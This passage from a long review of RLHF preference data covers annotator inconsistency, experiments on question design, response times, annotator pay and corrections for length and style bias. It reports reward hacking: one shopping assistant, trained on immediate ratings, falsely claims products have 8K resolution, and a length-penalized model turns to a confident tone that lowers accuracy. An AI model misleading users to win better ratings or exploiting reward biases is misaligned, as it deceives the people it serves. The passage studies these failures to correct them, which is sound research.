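| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

This is good evidence that some scores mean very little, but it does not show how common such scores are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also relies on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Someone could also give a greeting very different scores without guessing, by scoring it relative to the other answers on the screen.

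### Whether inconsistent annotators lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors do not cancel out, which would make them a more serious problem. Their evidence is that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

Their measure of consistency is open to question, though. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. In this simplified example, two people rate three prompts on each of two topics:

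| | Child safety | Company records | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Judges by detail | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 | 1.25 |

Both people might give the same ratings a year later, but the second counts as highly inconsistent because they distinguish mild requests from serious ones. People who judge by topic may also give high ratings to everything on an alarming subject. The 13-point gap could therefore reflect two ways of judging harm, even if no one was unsure.

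Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results, from repeated samples of five annotators, show 17 changed verdicts, or 11% of the 150 prompts. The 18.6% figure would fit if they had counted only about 91 prompts. Using only the less consistent annotators changed 11 verdicts. Some verdicts would probably change even with a random split of the annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

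### Can a better noise model solve the problem?

A modeller can reply that all these errors are just more complicated kinds of noise. For instance, a model can allow for guessing:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=(1-g)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}+g\,h$$

Here *g* is the share of answers that are guesses and *h* is the share of guesses that pick A. If *h* is above one half, the guesses favour A, so the model can represent biased errors. On a rating scale, even unbiased guesses can bias the average. If someone considers a prompt 80% harmful but half the time picks a random number from 0 to 100, their average rating will be 65.

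Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available. They point to the lean in harm ratings and also argue that the four kinds of response need different treatments, which a single noise model with extra parameters would obscure. In practice, such models handle guessing best, but only with the right data. Suppose 72% of people choose A and 23% change their answer when asked again. If everyone has a preference and sometimes misreports it, about 80% prefer A. If some people guess and the others never change their answers, 54% have a preference, and about 91% of those prefer A. A developer who wants to know the true level of support has to find out which explanation is right, for example by letting people decline to choose.

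Constructed preferences are harder to model. In the casino experiment, about half of people chose the long shot, but 88% priced it higher than the other bet. Pooling the two kinds of answer gives 69%, which matches neither the choices nor the prices. A model could estimate separately how people choose and how they set prices, but those estimates wouldn't show which of the two a developer should train on. Similarly, when annotators choose the more "helpful" response, a model that learns each annotator's tastes could predict all their choices without separating what they want from how they interpret the instructions.

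Ghafouri and colleagues therefore make a stronger argument about treatment than about lean. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model.

### A later test with trained models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from two datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison. Its method uses agreement between annotators to estimate how often each one is right, and infers whether the true result of each comparison is a win for one response or a tie. It drops the ties and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

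On the MultiPref dataset, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote. The table shows how Llama-3-8B performed on two automatic benchmarks after direct preference optimization on the remaining data.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, without the least confident answers | 36.1% | 45.2% |
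| Simple vote, with less weight on disputed comparisons | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Results inferred from annotators' reliability | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Inferred results and less weight on disputed comparisons | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from inferring the results and dropping more ties. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, scores rose in 32 of 36 cases, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. A statistical model can therefore help decide which answers to drop, which gives some support to both redesigning data collection and refining estimators.

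However, the test does not show that dropping answers from people who contradict themselves would help. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with other people, so an annotator with firm but unusual tastes would count as unreliable. They also assumed that every comparison has one true result. Their other dataset did not identify annotators, so they treated all answers in the same position on the list as coming from one person. Since the method still helped there, some of the benefit may come from dropping disputed comparisons.

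### Dropping answers, changing questions or modelling disagreement

If an answer is a non-attitude, a developer can drop it or give it less weight. Dropping answers to particular items is usually better than dropping annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled inconsistency in PluriHarms, differences between topics accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators, and demographic traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Removing annotators can also change whose values the data represent. For greetings and other routine exchanges, the researchers suggest asking only whether a response is acceptable, which preserves the information that either of two greetings will do.

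Developers can find many of these answers cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents apiece, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each person then has 100 repeats, so an estimated repeat rate of 77% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. They also suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, but 20 repeats give a margin of about 18 points, which is enough to identify only the most erratic annotators.

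A developer needs to ask a better question when preferences are constructed, when answers are measurement artifacts, or when annotators interpret the question differently. The developer can replace "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, then tell annotators how to weigh them. This won't uncover a preference that people already had. Slovic quotes a description that calls survey designers who do this "architects" building a defensible expression of value, rather than "archaeologists" uncovering one. The developer therefore has to justify the weights openly.

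When people give stable answers across repeats and rewordings and understand the question in the same way, their disagreement is worth modelling because averaging it away would lose information about what different people want. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when they adapted to each person. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers included interactions between traits. A developer who wants to model individual differences will therefore probably need several answers from each person.

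## Experiments that change the question

A developer who rewrites a question can't tell from the new answers alone whether they are better than the old ones. One way to find out is to give different versions to randomly chosen groups. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from either the version or chance. Several research teams have run such experiments, varying the layout of a form, the type of answer, the training people receive, or what they know when they answer.

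### The same tweets on different forms

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling form. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets and gave the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. The versions differed only in how they arranged two questions, one on whether a tweet contained offensive language and one on whether it contained hate speech.

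| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

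The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common arrangement in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two rows, people found more of whatever they looked for first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels from each version. On test labels pooled from all five versions, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The form changed the share of positive labels by about seven percentage points, but it changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most three. The experiment doesn't show which form is best, because there is no true count of offensive tweets.

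Labels still depend on the collection design when language models replace people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (September 2026) had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 designs. The models answered the two questions together, in either order, or separately. They saw one tweet at a time or six, and some designs also asked how confident they were. When a model repeated a design, the median agreement between its labels was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the design changed, agreement fell to 0.76. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

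A researcher who used one model and one design would see none of this variation. The usual margin of error for offensive language is 1.5 percentage points, but rises to 12.8 when it includes the choice of model and design. A trial with people can't predict how a design will affect models either. Asking both questions together lowered the rate at which people labeled text as offensive by 6 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7.

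Reiter and colleagues add that a model's stated confidence can't replace a test of several designs. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, since stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement across designs by only five or six points on average. But asking for confidence raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. These results come from labelling tweets, and the effects could be larger or smaller when comparing chatbot answers.

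### Ratings against rankings

Developers can ask annotators to rate each response on a scale or to choose between two responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of answer for the same responses and converted the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The converted ratings differed from the direct choices for about 59% of 500 pairs judged by people.

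Most of that disagreement involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 7. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. People also disagree when the format stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, counting half a point if only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, ratings and rankings agree 63% of the time. Changing the format may therefore add little to the ordinary disagreement between people.

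The format did matter when the researchers used the feedback to train reward models. They trained one on ratings and another on rankings, with both kinds of feedback coming from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then compared the selected responses with answers from an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the result | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on rankings |
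|---|---|---|
| By choosing between two answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating each answer | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluating in either format favours the model trained on that format. The evidence is weaker for ratings, because the ratings-trained model leads by less than one point in the second row. The table gives a modest reason to prefer rankings and a good reason to test a model with a different kind of question from the one used to train it.

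### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Unlike these experiments, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes defining a better question as one whose answers fit the statistical model that will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to make people answer as a chosen model predicts, instead of looking for a model that describes people well.

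They used the game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination. The two candidate models were partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip, and regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions. Knox's earlier work had found that regret was slightly better at predicting ordinary choices. Suppose the van is six steps from its destination. Each step costs 1 point, a coin adds 1, and the step that reaches the destination earns 50 instead of costing 1, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip the van drives three steps away and picks up a coin on the last step. In the other it drives three steps towards the destination.

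| | Away, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − 40 = 5 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The logistic formula gives someone who judges by partial return a 73% chance of choosing the coin, while someone who judges by regret chooses the second clip 99% of the time. Both know that coins are good, but an algorithm that assumes partial return could take the second person's choice as a sign that coins are bad.

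The researchers taught all participants the rewards but hid the rewards from the learning algorithm to check what it learned. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards one of the models. The table shows how often people chose the clip that each model favours, with the control group's figure first.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices that fit partial return | Choices that fit regret |
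|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to calculate and use it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. Rewards learned from these participants' answers also produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. But a developer who could display these numbers would already know the rewards, so this experiment only shows that people can be steered.

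Training participants is more practical. They learned to calculate the quantity, practised with feedback, and then answered questions such as which path had the highest "score so far". Training on regret led to better driving. Training on partial return made people's answers fit the model much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from the control group's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace this failure partly to the clips. When two clips have the same number of steps, choices based on partial return can't show whether driving costs money or earns it. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can settle this. The researchers deliberately included many such pairs when they displayed the numbers, but here they mostly used random moves. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early, the learned rewards improved. This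 explains why partial return training gave poor results, but not why the control group did better with the same clips. Untrained people probably judge partly by regret, so their choices also reflect whether the van is getting closer to its destination, and training removed some of that information.

In the third experiment, participants trained on the van and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Training on the partial return rule carried over to the new task, but training on the regret rule did not. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, since people trained on regret found it harder to focus, but that group rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, against 1.2 for the other group. Another explanation is that the control group already chose the lower-regret clip 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The algorithm still learned better rewards from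 the regret group than from the control group, even though the regret group's answers fitted the model no better. That could be chance, because the researchers judged the driving results by eye and not with a statistical test.

The easiest intervention is to change only the question's wording. The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return by ten points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. Two other questions were tested in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. Neither clearly moved people towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model. A developer would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

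These experiments are small. The 500 or so answers in a typical group came from ten people, but the tests treated the answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The researchers also removed people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups were no longer fully random. The results matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks than for ordinary chatbots.

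### Feedback after the consequences

Annotators usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. Their prediction depends partly on what the chatbot told them, which means the chatbot can get a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects feedback after a simulation has shown the outcome. Because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, exaggerating does not improve the chatbot's rating.

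In one experiment, researchers trained language models as shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons made by another language model simulating a customer. One assistant learned from ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings it gave after finding out whether the product met its needs. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The first assistant claimed that two of them did, while the second said that none did.

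The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. The value of a decision was −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
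| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence so far that changing the question can achieve something a better estimator can't. The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost equal. Among customers who used the first assistant, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision, so reweighting them or collecting more would not have shown which customers the assistant had misled.

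The task suits the method unusually well because the customer finds out at once whether the television has 8K resolution. Advice about a career or a bereavement cannot be checked this way, and if a simulator predicted the outcomes badly, the model would learn the wrong behavior. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

A simpler change is to help annotators check answers before they judge them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of having people correct preference data. A reward model improved by 1.1 points when annotators saw notes on each task, such as how objective it was and what a good answer needed. It improved by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. The same annotators corrected a different set of comparisons each time, and models trained on the uncorrected sets already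 differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 3.2-point gain is more convincing than the 1.1-point gain.

### Recording how long people take

A developer can also learn more from an answer without changing the question, by recording how long it took. Under the drift-diffusion model, quick decisions indicate strong preferences. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculate how much this information is worth. In their formula the benefit depends on how lopsided the choices are:

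| Share who choose the favourite | Labels without times that equal 100 labels with times |
|---|---|
| 73% | about 120 |
| 95% | about 320 |
| 99% | about 1,080 |

Response times still vary with the gap between two options when choices are nearly unanimous. To use the times, an algorithm must first estimate the average time for each comparison, and with a simple method, any error would carry over to the reward model. Sawarni and colleagues design a loss that cancels this error to a first approximation, much as a doubly robust estimator does. Their method beat learning from choices alone in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images.

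The benefit is largest for obvious choices, where reading may take up most of the recorded time. Sawarni and colleagues treat the reading time as known, which is plausible for pictures, but they note that for text it may depend on what people have to read. They also assume that everyone has the same values. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) lets each annotator have their own preferences, though everyone must still decide as the drift-diffusion model describes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* has a similar requirement and needs several annotators who share each set of values.

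Annotators also differ in speed, so four seconds may be slow for one person and fast for another. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers. It ranks those answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps, without assuming an exact relationship between time and preference strength. In simulations where each group had its own speed, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Those response times were artificial, and the tests on language used agreement between annotators instead. Recording times takes almost no effort, so developers could easily test the idea on real annotators.

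### Paying for careful answers

Working conditions may also affect answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing whether annotators' circumstances distort their choices, but presents this as a plausible hypothesis, not an established effect.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators' pay. In its model, an annotator either considers a comparison carefully, which takes effort, or picks at random. The employer can't see the effort and has to infer it from a sample of checked answers. Checking against an expert's answers works poorly because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert. The paper proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead.

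They then compare two contracts. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to measured quality. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could observe quality directly. With *n* checked answers, the loss shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\ \text{(fixed bonus)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\ \text{(proportional pay)}$$

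Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with a fixed bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay. They illustrate the argument with real annotation data, but they did not randomly assign annotators to contracts, so the effect on actual annotators is unknown. Paying for consistency could also backfire, since someone can be perfectly consistent with little effort by always picking the longer answer.

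### Whether training creates the preference

One objection to both training and incentives is that researchers are creating the preference they claim to measure. If people learn to choose the path with the higher score so far, their choices may show only that they learned the rule. The van experiment gives this objection some support. People trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Those trained on partial return still followed that rule in about three-quarters of their choices.

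Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply by distinguishing people's goals from how they express them. Asking for a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius changes the number reported but not the temperature itself. Similarly, they aim to change how people turn their goals into choices without changing the goals. No question is neutral in this respect, because people asked "Which path do you prefer?" must also settle on some way of judging. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point when they describe people constructing preferences from contextual cues.

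The distinction is sound, but the experiment can't show that training leaves people's own goals unchanged, because the researchers assigned the goals by telling participants what a coin or a sheep was worth. Assigning the goals did let them confirm that training hadn't merely taught people the game better. Better understanding should have made the answers fit both models, but each kind of training mainly improved the fit with its corresponding model. Someone judging which reply would best comfort a grieving friend brings their own goals, and training might change those as well.

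Developers can check the distinction when they know the goal independently, as in a game, or when later events reveal whether a choice served it, as with the television. Otherwise, they could run a partial test by training one random group to judge by partial return and another by regret, then analysing each group's answers with the matching model. If training changes only expression, both analyses should recover the same goals, provided the comparisons can identify them. A mismatch would mean that a model is wrong or that training changed what people wanted. A match would be some evidence that goals had not changed, but both kinds of training could have shifted them in the same way. Questions about how much people would pay may also create the values they are meant to record.

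How much this matters depends on whose preferences the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment from annotators whose answers serve as evidence or carry an authority of their own. It places InstructGPT mainly in the first category, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Training such annotators to apply a rule is ordinary instruction. But if a developer wants to learn what users prefer, the same training could replace the annotators' own preferences with the rule. Keeping a random tenth of annotators on the original question would at least show how much the training had changed people's choices.

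## Correcting known biases after collection

Developers often discover a bias only after they have paid for the data, when it is too late to change the question people were asked. If they know what the bias is, they can try to subtract it. This works only if the dataset records the feature that swayed people's choices and that feature varies at least partly independently of quality. Developers also need an outside standard to check the result against, because a correction can remove too much.

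Length is the easiest bias to correct, because a program can count the words in any answer, including those in old datasets.

### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks language models by their answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Its judgments favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and these answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they prompted it to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%.

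Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\tanh(d)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set *d* to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

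Removing the length term can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wordy model writes a longer answer than the baseline 80% of the time, and a terse model does so 20% of the time.

| | Wins when its answer is longer | Wins when its answer is shorter | Overall win rate | Win rate without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy model | 60% | 35% | 55% | 47% |
| Terse model | 65% | 40% | 45% | 53% |

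The terse model does better than the wordy model when each gives the longer answer, and also when each gives the shorter one. The wordy model leads overall only because it gives the longer answer more often. On the logistic scale, giving the longer answer adds about 0.5 for either model, and giving the shorter one subtracts about 0.5. With this length term set to zero, the terse model comes out ahead.

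The regression can separate the two effects here because both models write some long answers and some short ones. If the wordy model always wrote the longer answer, its 60% could reflect either good answers or the judge's preference for length. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes such a result mostly to the model. The penalty is meant to prevent someone from gaming the correction by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only the best ones of about the baseline's length. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute the resulting losses to the answers' shortness. In their test, the shortened answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%, and a corrected win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

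The outside standard was Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which is based on people's votes. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. Arena voters may also favour long answers, so closer agreement with them suggests only that the correction removed the judge's length bias beyond theirs. The evidence on manipulation is clearer. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers. Some manipulation is still possible, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the requested length.

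### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The Arena's operators later applied the same idea to human votes. Their ordinary scores come from a Bradley–Terry model with one strength per language model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. They measure length as

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

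so that answers of 520 and 500 tokens, or word fragments, count as nearly equal (0.02), while answers of 40 and 20 tokens count as very different (0.33). All language models share the same style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each one.

Length mattered far more than formatting. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. These changes show that style affects votes or is correlated with something that does, but not that the new ranking is more accurate, because the Arena has no outside standard to check it against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may track real quality. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning gives answers that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression may subtract some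 of that advantage. They proposed randomised trials of length and formatting, which would settle how much of the effect is style.

Such adjustments have since become routine. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the Arena's method to emojis and emotional tone, with the same caveat about hidden factors. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records regular updates up to October 2026, and the company maintains a style-controlled ranking of text models in its public data. But the controls still rely on observed votes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a preference for longer answers is not merely a spurious correlation, because longer answers tend to contain more information, and notes that existing corrections often overcorrect. Its own correction aims only to stop verbosity from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one on mathematics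 questions with known answers. The known answers give the correction an outside standard, but this works only for questions that have one right answer.

### Separating length from quality during training

Correcting a leaderboard changes only a ranking. But a language model trained with a reward model that has the same bias will learn to write longer answers, so several researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from the reward.

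Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices, and training adds a further loss:

$$\big|\text{corr}(r_{\text{quality}},\text{length})\big|-\text{corr}(r_{\text{length}},\text{length})$$

Minimising this loss pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A third term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

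The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, with little loss of overall accuracy. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test comparisons.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all comparisons | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| When people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| When people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The last row shows how much bias may remain. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still picked it less than half the time. One possible reason is that training measures the correlation between score and length across answers to many different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of the gap may also be legitimate, if the longer answer usually is better and the exceptions are close calls.

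Eight students preferred language models trained with ODIN to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The students had instructions to value brevity, but the researchers matched the models on average length, so their preference is reasonable evidence of better content. Later results on different data were less encouraging. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length, and the best method tested reduced it only to 0.468.

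Developers can also correct a finished reward model's scores without retraining it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve to many scored answers to estimate the average score at each length, then subtract that average from each answer's score. Suppose a long answer scores 2.3 and a short one 1.8, while answers of those lengths average 2.0 and 1.2. The corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the short answer now ranks higher. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

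The method assumes that, on average, answers of different lengths are equally good. If the long answers in the example score 0.8 more on average because they include dosages and warnings that the short ones leave out, the calculation removes a preference for useful detail. The scores alone can't be used to distinguish this preference from a bias towards padding. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answers with known winners, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train language models and found higher win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but this is weaker evidence for the correction because that benchmark makes a similar adjustment for length.

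### Rewriting answers to add flattery, jargon or vagueness

Flattery and vagueness are harder to count than words, and in ordinary data they tend to come mixed with other qualities. To isolate such features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite them again to remove it. Both versions had therefore been through a rewrite and differed mainly in that feature. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature to provide an independent standard for comparison.

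Four reward models disagreed with the majority of those people on 39.4% of pairs. The training data was partly responsible. Its annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

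The researchers took ordinary comparisons in which neither answer showed the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and their general accuracy barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

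Changes of three to five points could be chance with 100 pairs per feature, but the increases also have a plausible cause. Every added comparison marks the answer with the feature as the loser. Before the correction, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often, so lowering those rates further moved the models away from people's judgments. A developer should therefore measure the direction of a bias before correcting it. The method also only loosely counts as correcting data after collection, since it works by writing new answers in which the feature varies on its own.

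### When the bias moves somewhere else

Removing one bias can make a language model exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell by a fixed amount for every hundred tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its multiple-choice results held steady. The same training without the penalty caused neither the confident tone nor the drop in accuracy. The reward model presumably also gave confident answers higher scores, and with length penalized, sounding confident became the easier way to raise the reward.

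The usual tests would miss this. Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model may later write kinds of answers that are rare in that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The developer has to train a language model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to pick the best of many new answers, and then see what changed. The researchers recommend reporting length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed includes enough of this evidence to show that the bias is gone. Most may still be improvements, but the published results can't confirm it.

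### Labels flipped at random

Some annotator errors don't favor either answer, such as clicking the wrong button or misremembering which answer was on the left. If the developer knows how often these errors happen, simple algebra removes the resulting bias.

Write ℓ(A) for the loss when the label says that A won, and ℓ(B) for the loss when it says that B won. Suppose the annotator meant A, but labels flip with probability ε. The average loss in training is then (1 − ε)ℓ(A) + εℓ(B) instead of ℓ(A). To correct this, we can combine the loss for the recorded label, with weight *a*, and the loss for the opposite label, with weight *b*, and choose the weights so that the average comes out right:

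$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[a\,\ell(A)+b\,\ell(B)\big]+\varepsilon\big[a\,\ell(B)+b\,\ell(A)\big]=\ell(A)$$

The terms in ℓ(A) have to add up to one and those in ℓ(B) to zero, so

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+b\,\varepsilon=1,\qquad a\,\varepsilon+b(1-\varepsilon)=0$$

Adding these equations gives *a* + *b* = 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives (*a* − *b*)(1 − 2ε) = 1, which is where the divisor comes from. The solution is

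$$\text{corrected loss}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded label})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this loss to direct preference optimization. With a flip rate of 10%, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. If the model scores A one point above B, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. With one label in ten flipped, they average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

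The divisor, 1 − 2ε, also determines how many labels the correction needs. As ε approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the correction amplifies random error in the labels. The table shows how many noisy labels it takes to match the precision of 100 clean ones when people are almost evenly split.

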